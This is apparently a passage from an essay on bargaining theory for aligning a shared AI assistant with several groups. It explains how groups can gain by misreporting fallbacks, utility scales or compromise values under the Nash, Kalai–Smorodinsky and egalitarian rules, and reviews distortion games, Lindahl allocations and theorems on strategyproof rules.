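People gain less from a strong fallback in bargaining than the theory predicts. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had subjects divide a sum of money with a new opponent in each round. Both sides knew the sum and both disagreement payoffs, which varied randomly from 5% to 45% of the total. The standard rules predict that a bargainer whose disagreement payoff rises by a pound will get 50 pence more from the deal, the same slope of one half as in (1 + D)/2. The actual gain was about 20 pence when subjects made sealed demands and about 30 pence when they could exchange offers freely. Changes in the stakes made little difference. Risk aversion could not explain the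 weak response, but a simple model in which people also care about the other side's payoff could.

One explanation is that bargainers are drawn to an even split. To test this, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, had 176 subjects earn their fallbacks by converting letters into numbers, at 15 pence per word, before bargaining over £10. In about a quarter of the 440 pairings, one subject earned a fallback worth more than half the total, so an even split would have left that subject worse off than no deal.

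The researchers added the effect of a subject's own fallback to the effect of the opponent's. In theory, the sum should be 1. When neither fallback exceeded half, it was 0.27 with sealed demands and 0.67 with free offers. When one did, it rose to 0.70 with sealed demands and 0.82 with free offers, and only the 0.82 was statistically compatible with 1. Even splits made up 54% of agreements with sealed demands and 42% with free offers when neither fallback exceeded half, but only 5% and 8% when one did.

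If two risk-neutral groups bargained like the subjects who exchanged offers in 2013, raising one group's fallback from 0 to 0.5 would increase its payoff by about 0.15, compared with 0.25 under a mediator's formula. Those subjects were responding to real fallbacks that both sides could see, so an unsupported claim would probably have influenced them less. Replacing face-to-face talks with a formula may therefore make it more profitable to lie about a fallback.

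### What "no agreement" means for a shared AI

A mediator can check some of the possible fallbacks for a shared assistant more easily than others.

The simplest disagreement outcome is that nobody gets an assistant. Everyone can see whether that has happened, but its value to each group is private. If a group says it would rather have no assistant than one with a setting below 0.5, testing a model can't prove it wrong, because the claim is about the group's own preferences. The payoff from this outcome is therefore the easiest kind of disagreement payoff to inflate.

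Alternatively, the developer's default could remain in use if the groups fail to agree. The mediator can run this model and measure what it does, much as Han and colleagues measure each population's prediction error under a baseline model. A group still has to report how much it values that behavior, but it must use the same utility function for the default and the new proposals, so it can't raise its reported value for the default without changing its other reports.

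The groups then have a reason to fight over the default. Suppose the five groups' default is an older assistant that gives each group 60% of what a new one would give it at the same setting. If the old assistant has a setting of 0.2, A's disagreement payoff is 0.12 and each opponent's is 0.48. The new assistant's setting is then 0.2 under the Nash rule and 0.32 under the other two rules. If the old setting is 0.5, every group's disagreement payoff is 0.3, and the new setting is 0.38 under the Nash rule and 0.5 under the other two. A mediator who fixes the disagreement payoffs by rule, without asking the groups, still has to justify the choice of default. If the old assistant were as good as the new one, any change of setting would make some group worse off, so the default would stay.

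A group might also plan to use its own model. If the model already exists, the mediator can test it the same way as the developer's default. If the model is only planned, the mediator has to judge a forecast of its cost and quality, which the group has an incentive to make optimistic.

When a group leaves to build its own model, the others may not have to stop. A's power in the five-group example depends only on its veto. If the other four could continue without A, they would choose a setting of 0, get a payoff of 1 each and have no reason to offer A anything. If losing A's funding would instead cut their payoff to 0.9, the Nash rule would pick a setting of 0.02 under honest reports, and the talks would end if A claimed a disagreement payoff above 0.1. The mediator can usually find out from the developer whether the project would go ahead without A, and the answer limits how much A can gain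 by bluffing.

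## Misreporting the scale, the best outcome and the value of a compromise

A mediator who has verified every fallback still relies on the groups to report how much they value each policy. In the three-option example, each group values its own favorite at 1, the compromise at 0.6, and both the other's favorite and no agreement at 0. If both groups report honestly, all three rules select the compromise, and A's true payoff is 0.6. A can try to raise its payoff by misreporting any of its values. B stays honest in every case below.

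### Scale

Suppose A halves all its numbers and reports 0.5, 0.3 and 0. The compromise now appears to give A a gain of 0.3 and B 0.6. The egalitarian rule maximizes the smaller gain, so it chooses A's favorite with some probability q and the compromise otherwise. A's reported gain is then 0.3 + 0.2q and B's is 0.6 − 0.6q, which are equal at q = 0.375. A's true payoff is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.75, and B's is 0.375.

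If A multiplies its numbers by any factor s below 1, its true payoff is 3/(3 + 2s). Dividing its numbers by ten gives A a payoff of 0.94, and the payoff approaches 1 as s approaches 0. Doubling the numbers makes A look better off than it is, and its true payoff falls to 0.375.

Misreporting the scale does not change the outcome under the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. Halving A's numbers halves the Nash product at every outcome, so the same outcome still has the largest product. The halving also cancels in the Kalai–Smorodinsky fractions. Economists call this property scale invariance.

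Whether a group should shrink or inflate its numbers depends on the rule and on what the numbers measure. A group that reports costs should inflate them. Hall, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria*, use the example of electric vehicles competing for limited charging capacity. Tripling one vehicle's cost scale shifts the choice in that vehicle's favor if the rule protects whoever is worst off, but does not change the choice under the Nash rule. They also note that the more a rule compares the parties' numbers, the more sensitive it is to misreporting.

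Inflating its numbers also helps A under the utilitarian rule, which picks the outcome with the largest sum of payoffs. If A doubles its numbers, its favorite has a reported total of 2 and the compromise only 1.8, so A gets its favorite outright. AI developers come close to this rule when they train a model on the sum of several reward functions. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling a reward function can change how GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, ranks responses. The paper's variant avoids this by normalizing each reward function.

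A's choices can't reveal whether it has misreported its scale, because a group with payoffs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0 accepts exactly the same gambles as one with payoffs of 1, 0.6 and 0. The numbers are false only if they are supposed to measure something concrete, such as money. For the same reason, a rule that responds to scale can't be strategyproof. If two groups had identical preferences and the rule treated one better because of its reported scale, the other could gain by copying that report. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) likewise argues that one should expect any truthful mechanism to be scale-invariant, and on that basis recommends maximizing the Nash product when people share scarce resources.

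### The best outcome

Now suppose A reports the compromise and B's favorite honestly but claims that its own favorite is worth 1.2. At the compromise, A now appears to get 0.6/1.2, or 50% of its best payoff, while B gets 60%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule evens this out by mixing in A's favorite with probability q:

(0.6 + 0.6q)/1.2 = 0.6 − 0.6q, so q = 1/11.

A's true payoff rises to 0.6 + 0.4/11, or about 0.636, and B's falls to 0.545.

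The Nash and egalitarian rules still choose the compromise. Both satisfy Nash's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which removing rejected options can't change the choice. Adding options can therefore change the choice only if one of the new ones wins. A's false claim adds only payoff combinations from lotteries that include A's favorite. When such a lottery mixes A's favorite with the compromise, its Nash product is (0.6 + 0.6q)(0.6 − 0.6q) = 0.36(1 − q²), which is largest at q = 0. The egalitarian rule rejects these mixtures because they push B below 0.6.

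The Nash outcome starts to change once A's claim exceeds 1.2, and at 1.4 A's true payoff is 0.65. A claim above 1.5 backfires under every rule, because a lottery between the two favorites then appears better for both groups than the compromise. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules select a fair coin toss between the favorites, which gives A only 0.5. The egalitarian rule gives A even less. If A claims that its favorite is worth 2, the rule picks that policy only a third of the time, so that both reported gains equal 2/3, and A's true payoff is 1/3.

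The egalitarian rule discourages exaggeration because it is monotonic, meaning that no group's payoff falls when the feasible set grows. If A overstates some payoffs and understates none, the reported set grows, so B can't end up worse off. The honest outcome was already efficient, so A can't gain. To gain by misreporting under this rule, a group has to make itself look worse off than it is.

Kalai and Smorodinsky required a weaker form of monotonicity, under which a group's payoff can't fall when the feasible set grows and the other groups' best payoffs stay the same. A's claim of 1.2 meets these conditions, so A's reported payoff can't fall, but B has no such protection. The property rewards a group that falsely claims better opportunities as much as one that really has them.

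A can also lower B's best payoff. Suppose A reports its own favorite and the compromise honestly but claims that B's favorite gives it −1, which is worse than no agreement. The mediator then rules out lotteries in which B's favorite is too likely, and B's best payoff drops from 1 to 0.75. Since the compromise now appears to give B 80% of its best payoff, the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome shifts toward A, whose true payoff rises to 0.667. With more extreme claims it approaches 0.714. The claim doesn't change the Nash and egalitarian outcomes, because it only removes options that those rules would not have selected anyway. A mediator who uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule therefore has to check what groups report even about policies that nobody expects to be chosen.

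### Why normalizing the reports doesn't solve the problem

To stop a group from shrinking its numbers under the egalitarian rule, the mediator could put all the reports on the same scale, with each group's disagreement payoff set to 0 and its best payoff set to 1. It would then maximize the smallest gain. If A reports 0.5, 0.3 and 0, the mediator divides by 0.5 and recovers 1, 0.6 and 0, so the lie has no effect.

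The rule that maximizes the smallest normalized gain, (uᵢ − dᵢ)/(bᵢ − dᵢ), is the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and its outcome changes with the same lies about best payoffs. If A reports 1.2, 0.6 and 0, normalization turns the report into 1, 0.5 and 0, and A's true payoff is again 0.636. Without normalization, this report would not have changed the egalitarian outcome. Normalization also removes the guarantee that no group loses when the feasible set grows.

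The change matters in practice because groups often differ a lot in how much they could gain. Han and colleagues compared pairs of groups in 400 combinations of US state, predictive feature and way of dividing workers. One group's possible gain ranged from 0.04 to 3.48 times the other's, and the two were within about 25% of each other in only 27% of cases.

Han and colleagues can normalize safely because they compute each group's best payoff from data. If a mediator instead takes the best payoff from a group's own report, the group can choose the number its payoffs are divided by. AI training has a similar difficulty even without strategic groups. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that one existing method rescales each reward by its minimum and maximum, which developers have to know in advance. The paper's own method scores each response against the others in the same batch, and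 in two comparisons it reached nearly the same trade-offs without needing the range. This helps if the scores come from reward models that the groups don't control.

Agents can also manipulate the proportions within a normalized report. Aldridge (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Matching*, assigns objects to agents who report how much they care about each feature. Without normalization, one agent could change the assignment by doubling its numbers. Aldridge fixed this by dividing every report by its length, but showed that an agent could still gain by shifting weight from one feature to another. In the paper's example, the agent got an object worth 6.378 to it instead of one worth 6.041.

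### The value of a compromise

The proportion that matters in the three-option example is the value of the compromise relative to A's favorite. Suppose A reports 0.45 instead of an honest 0.6. If the Nash rule mixes in A's favorite with probability q, the product is

(0.45 + 0.55q) × 0.6(1 − q).

The Nash product is largest where 0.55(1 − q) = 0.45 + 0.55q, so q = 1/11 and A's true payoff is 0.636. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules set 0.45 + 0.55q equal to 0.6(1 − q), so q = 0.13 and A's true payoff is 0.652.

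If A reports 0.5 for the compromise, the Nash rule still selects it. Any small probability of A's favorite lowers B's payoff by the same percentage as it raises A's reported payoff, so the product doesn't grow. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian outcomes change with any understatement, however small. At 0.5, both rules give A 0.636. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would also give A 0.636 if A had instead claimed 1.2 for its favorite, because the rule is scale-invariant and the two reports differ only in scale. The Nash outcome doesn't change with small understatements because the feasible set has a corner at the compromise. In the one-setting example, where the setting can move smoothly, even a slight change in A's curve changes the Nash outcome.

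At a report just above 0.4, all three rules give A about 0.667, the most A can get by understating the compromise's value and only 11% more than A gets by reporting honestly. If A reports less than 0.4, the reported values of the compromise add up to less than 1, so some lottery between the two favorites appears better for both groups than the compromise. At a report of 0.39, for example, a 39.5% chance of A's favorite appears to give A 0.395 and B 0.605. All three rules then drop the compromise and toss a fair coin between the favorites, and A's true payoff falls to 0.5. B gets about 0.5 on either side of the threshold, so only A loses when A's report falls below it.

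A has to know B's numbers to avoid understating the compromise's value by too much. Suppose A expects B to report 0.6 for the compromise and reports 0.42. If B actually reports 0.55, the two values add up to 0.97, less than 1, so A gets the coin toss, worth 0.5. An honest report would have given A 0.6 under the Nash rule and 0.571 under the other two.

Stuart Armstrong's *In the Pareto world liars prosper* proves that a player can sometimes gain by lying under any rule that always picks an efficient outcome and treats both players alike when their positions are identical. To remove this kind of lie, the mediator must give up at least one of those two properties.

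In the first problem, players X and Y each value a compromise at 0.95 and their own favorites at 1, so the rule must pick the compromise. Y then claims that the compromise is worth only 0.4. If the rule responds by mixing in Y's favorite, Y gains. Otherwise it must pick the compromise or a mixture of the compromise and X's favorite. In the second problem, the best equal outcome is worth 0.55 to each player, and X overstates its payoffs from two other policies so that the reports match those in the first problem after Y's lie. The rule has to give the same answer to both, and X's true payoff from it is at least 0.6. So either Y gains by lying in the first problem or X gains by lying in the second.

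Armstrong points out that the proof only applies to efficient rules. For example, a coin toss whose winner picks the policy gives nobody a reason to lie. In the three-option example, this would give each group 0.5 instead of 0.6.

A can gain much more than 11% if it reports that a policy is worse than no agreement. Stuart Armstrong's *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (2013) shows that a player who knows everyone's preferences can make the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky rule pick any single policy that both sides prefer to no agreement. The player lowers its reported payoffs from all the other policies until it appears to prefer no agreement to any of them. In the three-option example, A's favorite leaves B with no gain, so A can only get close to it. If A reports a payoff of −1 for both the compromise and B's favorite, its true payoff is 0.75 under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky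 rules and 0.667 under the egalitarian rule. Reporting −9 instead raises these to 0.95 and 0.909. This has much the same effect as inflating the disagreement payoff, even though the mediator has fixed that payoff at 0.

Nash bargaining is already one of the methods for aligning a model with groups that disagree. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) lists one version under approaches that don't model the groups as players, and discusses strategic reporting separately. Because Nash bargaining is scale invariant, the outcome doesn't change if groups use different units, but a group can still lie about how much it values a compromise.

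### How each rule responds to each lie

The table gives A's true payoff. Every row except the last uses the three-option example. With only three options, lying about risk aversion is the same as lying about the value of the compromise, so the last row uses the one-setting example and shows A's payoff from honest reporting in brackets.

| What A reports | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
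| The truth | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Scale: all numbers halved | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Best payoff: own favorite at 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.636 | 0.6 |
| B's favorite at −1 | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.6 |
| Compromise at 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.636 | 0.636 |
| Compromise at 0.45 | 0.636 | 0.652 | 0.652 |
| Compromise just above 0.4 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Compromise below 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Compromise and B's favorite at −1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.667 |
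| Disagreement payoff at 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.765 | 0.8 |
| Risk attitude: x instead of √x | 0.707 (0.577) | 0.707 (0.618) | 0.707 (0.618) |

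## What happens when every group misreports

In the three-option example, A gained by reporting 0.45 for the compromise because B honestly reported 0.6. But B has the same incentive. If both report 0.45, the two values add up to less than 1, so a coin toss between the favorites appears better for both groups than the compromise. All three rules then lead to the coin toss, and each group gets 0.5 instead of the 0.6 it would have gotten if both had been honest.

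Economists predict what groups will report by treating the reporting as a game. In a distortion game, each group chooses which utility function to report, a bargaining rule determines the outcome from the reports, and each group judges that outcome by its true utility function. A set of reports is a Nash equilibrium if no group can gain by changing only its own report. Gómez credits the technique to Kurz, who used it to study taxation.

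Two reports of 0.45 are not an equilibrium. If B reports 0.45, A does better by telling the truth, because the values then add up to 1.05 and the mediator mixes the compromise with a small chance of B's favorite. A gets 0.545 under the Nash rule and 0.522 under the other two, compared with 0.5 from the coin toss.

If both groups report less than 0.4, however, neither can gain by restoring the compromise on its own. An honest 0.6 from A would leave the total below 1. If A overstated the compromise's value enough to push the total above 1, the mediator would mix in so much of B's favorite that A would get less than 0.5. Both groups would prefer the honest outcome, but they can reach it only if both change their reports. The potential loss is larger when the compromise is better. If the compromise were worth 0.95 to each group, reports below 0.05 from both would also be an equilibrium, and each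 group would lose almost half of its payoff.

The same game has better equilibria. If both groups report exactly 0.5, the compromise appears just as good as the coin toss, and a mediator who breaks ties in favor of the compromise gives each group 0.6. A lower report leads to the coin toss, and a higher one gains nothing. Other pairs of reports that add up to 1 are also stable, as long as A's report is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the mediator uses the compromise as much as it can. If A reports 0.4 and B honestly reports 0.6, A gets 0.667 and B gets 0.5. Groups can therefore exaggerate without losing the compromise if they can predict each other's reports, but they may lose it if they have to guess.

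Honest reporting is an equilibrium only for some true preferences. *Self-optimality and efficiency in utility distortion games* (1992) calls these preferences "self-optimal". In the three-option example, true values of 0.5 and 0.5 for the compromise would be self-optimal if ties went to the compromise, but values of 0.6 and 0.6 are not.

### A floor of half the best payoff

In every equilibrium so far, each group gets at least 0.5, half of its best payoff. With two groups and disagreement payoffs of 0, the Nash rule always gives each group at least half of its best reported payoff.

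To see why, suppose the rule picked an outcome that gave A less than half of its best payoff. The mediator could move probability p from that outcome to A's best one. B would lose at most a fraction p of its payoff, while A would gain more than a fraction p of its own, because A has more left to gain than it already has. For a small enough p, the product of their payoffs would rise, so the rule can't have picked that outcome.

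The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has the same floor. A coin toss between the two groups' best outcomes gives each group at least half of its best payoff, and the rule gives both groups the largest equal fraction possible. The egalitarian rule can give a group less than half, as it did when A claimed that its favorite was worth 2 and got a reported payoff of only 2/3.

An honest group's reported payoffs are its true payoffs, so the floor guarantees it at least half of its true best payoff, even if the other group lies about its risk attitude or the value of a compromise. Gómez credits Sobel with noticing that this matters for distortion games. Either group can choose to be honest, so no equilibrium gives either group less than half of its best payoff. With n groups, the same argument guarantees each at least 1/n.

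But the other side can lower an honest group's best payoff by overstating its own disagreement payoff. Suppose A and B bargain over a single setting with utilities x and 1 − x, and A falsely claims that its disagreement payoff is 0.9. B's best possible payoff then drops from 1 to 0.1, and the Nash rule gives B 0.05, exactly half of that. The floor therefore helps an honest group only if the mediator has fixed the disagreement payoffs and doesn't let groups claim that a policy is worse than no agreement.

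*Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta, 2016) measures how much is lost when everybody misreports under the Nash rule. The players divide goods that each uses privately. The paper compares the geometric mean of the players' payoffs (the nth root of the Nash product) under honest reports with the mean in the worst equilibrium. If the goods can replace one another, misreporting reduces the mean by at most a factor of 2, and in some cases by a factor of about 1.44. If the goods are useful only together, like left and right shoes, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of players. Even then, with equal budgets, each of n players gets at least 1/n of the value it would get from having all the goods.

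### Dividing one good or several

Misreporting is easiest to predict when two groups divide one good and the mediator accepts only concave utility functions. Crawford and Varian showed that each group then does best by reporting a linear utility function, whatever the other group reports. The Nash rule therefore splits the good equally, which in the one-setting example means a setting of 1/2.

How much misreporting changes the outcome depends on the groups' true preferences. If only one group is cautious, as when the utilities are √x and 1 − x, it gains at the other's expense by hiding its caution. If the utilities are √x and √(1 − x), the honest setting is already 1/2, so misreporting by both groups leaves it unchanged.

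None of these lies leads to a setting that is worse for both groups than another, because any move between 0 and 1 that helps one group hurts the other. A mediator could still make both groups worse off by breaking a tie badly. If both groups report linear utilities, a certain setting of 1/2 ties with a coin toss between 0 and 1. But if their true utilities are √x and √(1 − x), each group gets a utility of 0.707 from the certain setting and an expected utility of only 0.5 from the coin toss.

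Under the egalitarian rule, no pair of reports is stable unless the mediator also fixes the scale or sets a minimum. If A multiplies its numbers by s and B multiplies its own by t, straight-line reports lead to a setting of t/(s + t), so each group wants to report smaller numbers than the other.

With several goods, groups can also lie about which goods they prefer. Suppose two players get equal amounts of play money, and goods are priced so that the players together want to buy exactly what is available. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, proved that the resulting division, calculated from the players' true preferences, is also one possible equilibrium outcome when both can misreport. This holds under a class of bargaining rules that includes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules.

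Suppose groups A and B are dividing 100 daytime hours and 100 nighttime hours of an assistant's running time. A would spend two-thirds of any budget on daytime hours, and B would spend two-thirds on nighttime hours. If each group has 100 tokens and every hour costs one token, A buys 67 daytime and 33 nighttime hours, and B buys the rest. In the distortion game, both groups reach the same division by claiming that all hours are equally valuable. B's claim entitles it to 100 hours under the half-of-best floor, so A can't get more than 100 hours in total, whatever it reports. A's preferred way to divide those 100 hours is 67 daytime and 33 nighttime.

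Both reports value all hours equally, so every division that gives each group 100 hours ties, and the result depends on the mediator's tie-breaking rule. In the version of the game Kıbrıs uses, each player names a complete allocation along with its utility function. If the average of the named allocations is among the tied outcomes, the mediator picks it.

Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* extends the result to any number of players under a rule that rescales each player's payoffs to a common range and adds them up. It also gives conditions under which the market outcomes are the only equilibria without randomized reports. In general there are others. Gómez notes that Sobel's 1981 paper contains an equilibrium with nonlinear reports, and that nobody had characterized the full set of equilibria by 2003.

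### Paying for something everyone shares

A shared assistant is more like a public good than a stock of hours. Kıbrıs analyzes a distortion game in which several parties decide how much of a public good to produce and how to share the cost. Each party starts with some money, and each dollar spent on the public good produces a dollar's worth of it.

Market prices have to be adapted for a public good because every party gets the same amount of it, however much each wants. In a Lindahl allocation, named after the economist Erik Lindahl, each party has its own price per unit. These prices add up to the cost of a unit and are set so that every party wants to buy the same amount.

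Suppose A and B each have $50 million they can spend on a shared assistant. Whatever the price, A would spend 80% of its money on the assistant and B would spend 40%. If A pays two-thirds of each dollar of cost and B pays one-third, both choose a $60 million assistant, and their payments of $40 million and $20 million cover its cost. These shares are their personalized prices.

Kıbrıs proves that every Lindahl allocation for the true preferences is an equilibrium of the distortion game. In the example, A claims that each dollar spent on the assistant is worth a constant 67 cents to it, and B claims 33 cents. A can't get B to pay more than 33 cents per dollar, because by B's report such a deal would leave B worse off than no deal. So A has to pay at least 67 cents, and at that price it wants a $60 million assistant. The same reasoning applies to B at 33 cents. The two groups also can't both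 gain by changing their reports together.

The two claims add up to exactly one dollar, so the mediator sees a project that only breaks even at any size, with no gains for a bargaining rule to divide. The theorem therefore holds for every rule that picks efficient outcomes and leaves no group below its disagreement payoff, including all three rules here. As in the division of hours, the mediator must still break a tie, this time between different sizes of assistant.

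The converse, that every equilibrium in straight-line reports is a Lindahl allocation, needs a condition that Kıbrıs calls interiority. Each party must strictly prefer any combination that includes some money and some of the public good to any combination that lacks either one. The condition fails for a group that would spend its last dollar on the assistant, or one that could do without it. It also fails for every group with quasilinear utility, a common assumption in economics under which an extra dollar is always worth the same to the group.

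Kıbrıs gives three examples of what can go wrong without interiority. Two use artificial rules that let either A or B dictate the outcome, depending on whether A's report is above or below a threshold. In one, A and B start with $50 million each. B spends everything, A keeps $30 million, and $70 million goes to the public good. Both would be better off if A spent another $10 million, but any change to A's report would produce a worse outcome for A. In the other, the outcome is efficient, but A pays 75 cents per dollar for a public good whose last dollar is worth only 50 cents to A.

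The remaining example is more worrying because it also applies to continuous rules, under which a small change in the reports never makes the outcome jump. Both groups claim so little interest that their claims add up to less than the cost, and nothing is produced. Suppose the first dollars spent on an assistant are worth 70 cents each to A and 70 cents each to B, and later dollars are worth less. Together the groups should build it. But if B claims that it is worthless, A would have to pay the full cost, so A might as well claim the same. Kıbrıs shows that, with two groups and a continuous rule, an equilibrium in straight-line reports can fail to give a Lindahl allocation only in this way.

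Interiority rules this out because a group that considers the assistant indispensable would pay for some of it alone. A developer relying on this result would therefore have to know that every group considers the assistant indispensable.

### Reports that bend upward

The results for one good and for several goods all assumed that the parties report concave, or risk-averse, utility functions. Gómez sees no reason why someone willing to lie about their utility function would only report a risk-averse one. A mediator can insist on concave reports, but two parties who negotiate without a mediator can't enforce that limit.

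Gómez drops the limit for two parties whose rankings of the outcomes are public, and assumes that a coin toss decides which party gets everything if the reports make the feasible set nonconvex. The game then has many equilibria. Apart from the coin toss, any efficient outcome that each party likes at least as much as the toss can be an equilibrium outcome. In such an equilibrium, the reported payoffs always lie on a straight line, and each party gets exactly half of its reported best payoff.

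Suppose the true utilities in the one-setting example are √x and √(1 − x). Honest reports lead to a setting of 1/2, which gives each group a payoff of 0.707. If A instead reports 1 − √(1 − x), which bends upward and describes a group that likes gambles, A's reported payoff and B's honest one add up to exactly 1 at every setting. The Nash rule then gives each group a reported payoff of 1/2, which corresponds to a setting of 3/4 if ties between a certain setting and a lottery go to the certain setting. A's true payoff rises to 0.866 and B's falls to 0.5.

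B can't improve on this. A's report gives the setting 3/4 a value of exactly 1/2, and the floor promises A at least that much, so no report from B can lower the setting. B could leave a dent in the feasible set and force the coin toss, but that is also worth 0.5 to B. The floor protects honest groups, but a dishonest group can also use it to make a demand. Breaking ties with a lottery wouldn't help much, because A could bend its reported curve slightly less and get a setting just below 3/4.

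If B had committed first, it could have obtained a setting of 1/4 in the same way. Every setting between 1/4 and 3/4 is an equilibrium, and whoever commits first can choose among them. If both groups try this at once, with A reporting 1 − √(1 − x) and B reporting 1 − √x, every fixed setting between 0 and 1 appears worse than a coin toss between the two extremes. The mediator tosses the coin, and each group gets 0.5 instead of 0.707. Each demand would have succeeded alone, but together they fail, as incompatible claims about disagreement payoffs do.

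Opening sealed reports together would remove the advantage of going first but not the risk of a clash. Accepting only concave reports would remove both problems here and restore the setting of 1/2. But in Gómez's example, where one party is more cautious than the other, the more cautious party always gets half of the goods under this restriction and between a quarter and a half without it. The mediator also still has to choose the scale on which a report counts as concave.

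### When there is nothing to trade

The parties in Kıbrıs's model can pay different amounts for the same public good. Groups that bargain only over how an assistant behaves have no such payments to adjust. In the one-setting example, A can't compensate B for a higher setting, so there is no personalized price to report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) models the people who label training data similarly, with each person's payoff depending only on the single policy that training produces.

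In *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2020) keep the personalized prices but replace the private good with play money. Each group gets one unit of this money, which is worthless outside the procedure, and faces its own price for every policy. It then buys its favorite affordable lottery over policies. The prices are in equilibrium when all groups choose the same lottery and no other lottery would bring in more play money.

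In the three-option example, A could face a price of 1 for the compromise, 1.67 for its own favorite and 0 for B's favorite, and B's prices would mirror these. A can buy either the compromise or a 60% chance of its favorite, which are equally good for A. The two groups' prices add up to 2 for the compromise and only 1.67 for either favorite, so the compromise is a Lindahl outcome.

For two groups, Gul and Pesendorfer prove that the Lindahl outcomes are exactly the efficient outcomes that give each group at least half of its best payoff. Gómez found the same condition for equilibria when both groups misreport. In the three-option example, the Lindahl payoffs range from 0.667 for A and 0.5 for B, through 0.6 for each, to 0.5 for A and 0.667 for B. The stable pairs of reports that add up to 1 produce the same range. But Gul and Pesendorfer assume that the prices fit the groups' true preferences,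 and don't ask whether a group could gain by lying to whoever sets the prices.

The match does not hold for three groups. Suppose one policy gives three groups payoffs of 1, 1 and 1/2, and another gives them 1/3, 1/3 and 1. The second is efficient and gives each group at least a third of its best payoff, but Gul and Pesendorfer show that no set of prices supports it.

A simpler procedure, without a private good, takes the average of the ideal settings that the groups report. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, worked out how groups misreport when each wants the result to be as close as possible to its own target. If all the targets differ, every group except at most one reports the most extreme value allowed. The exception, if there is one, gets exactly its target.

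Suppose three groups want settings of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and the AI uses the average of their reports, which can range from 0 to 1. Honest reports average 0.5. In equilibrium, the group that wants 0.2 reports 0, the group that wants 0.9 reports 1, and the middle group reports 0.2, which brings the average to the 0.4 it wants. When groups choose several settings at once, each with its own permitted range, the same thing happens separately for each setting. Averaging isn't one of the three bargaining rules, but it is a common way to combine numerical reports, and it shows that groups can exaggerate even when they have nothing to trade.

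Li and colleagues also describe how groups could reach such an equilibrium without knowing each other's targets. The groups take turns reporting, and each responds to the others' latest reports. The bargaining results need a similar process, because an equilibrium predicts behavior only if each group correctly anticipates what the others will report. Groups that each submit one sealed report about an assistant can't adjust to each other this way, so their reports can prevent a compromise even without forming an equilibrium.

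Kıbrıs warns that the conclusions may change dramatically if the parties take part in several negotiations at once, and that parties could also lie about how much money they have if others can't observe it. Hospitals that negotiate over an assistant's medical answers may also be negotiating with the same developer over prices, privacy and technical support. They could then concede in one negotiation to get a better setting in another. This would give the parties something to trade again, but the bargain would no longer fit the models in which each party misreports once, about one outcome.

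## How much a group can gain under each rule

Groups that misreport their preferences can miss a compromise that they all wanted, so a mediator would like a rule under which no group ever benefits from lying. Such rules exist, but theorems going back to the 1970s show that each has a serious defect. A mediator can more usefully ask how much a group can gain by lying, which varies widely between rules.

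### Why no good rule is strategyproof

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard 1977) studies rules that turn voters' rankings of the options into a lottery over them. It proves that any strategyproof rule of this kind must be a random mixture of procedures, each of which either depends on one voter alone or can choose between only two fixed options. One such rule draws a ballot at random and adopts its first choice. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them.

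Nobody can gain by lying under either procedure, but both lose some of the benefit of a good compromise. In the three-option example, drawing a ballot is equivalent to a coin toss, which gives each group 0.5 on average instead of the 0.6 it would get from the compromise. If the mediator draws two options, A and B disagree about every pair, so a coin toss breaks the tie. Each policy then has a one-in-three chance of being chosen, and each group gets 0.533 on average.

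Gibbard also showed that, with three or more options, a strategyproof rule must be a dictatorship if it never picks a lottery when everybody would prefer a different one. He then studied procedures in which voters can submit messages other than rankings, in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978). Using utility numbers, as the three bargaining rules do, doesn't prevent misreporting either. According to *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020), Hylland proved in 1980 that every efficient rule except a dictatorship is open to misreporting.

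A mediator can achieve more by using an approval ballot, which asks each group only which policies it finds acceptable. A group's payoff is the total probability, or share of conversations, that goes to those policies. Giving everything to the policy with the most approvals is both strategyproof and efficient, but a group that doesn't approve of the winner gets nothing.

In *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (2023), Brandl, Brandt and colleagues present a 2021 theorem that, with at least six groups and four policies, no rule can be strategyproof and efficient and also give every group a positive payoff. They found the proof by computer search, and it uses 386 sets of ballots. A shorter proof needs only five groups but assumes that the rule treats all groups alike and all policies alike.

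| Group | Policies it approves |
|---|---|
| 1 | W |
| 2 | W, Y |
| 3 | W, Z |
| 4 | X, Y |
| 5 | W, X (honest) or X, Z (false) |

Suppose group 5 reports honestly. Swapping the names of X and Y gives the same set of ballots, with groups 2 and 5 trading places, so X and Y must get equal shares. Group 4 approves only X and Y, so both shares are positive. Group 5 doesn't approve Y, so its payoff is less than 1.

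Now suppose group 5 claims to approve X and Z. Swapping Y and Z gives the same set of ballots, so these two policies must get equal shares. If those shares were positive, the mediator could move Y's share to W and Z's share to X. By the reported preferences, group 1 would gain and no group would lose. An efficient rule therefore gives everything to W and X. Group 5 really approves both, so its payoff rises to 1.

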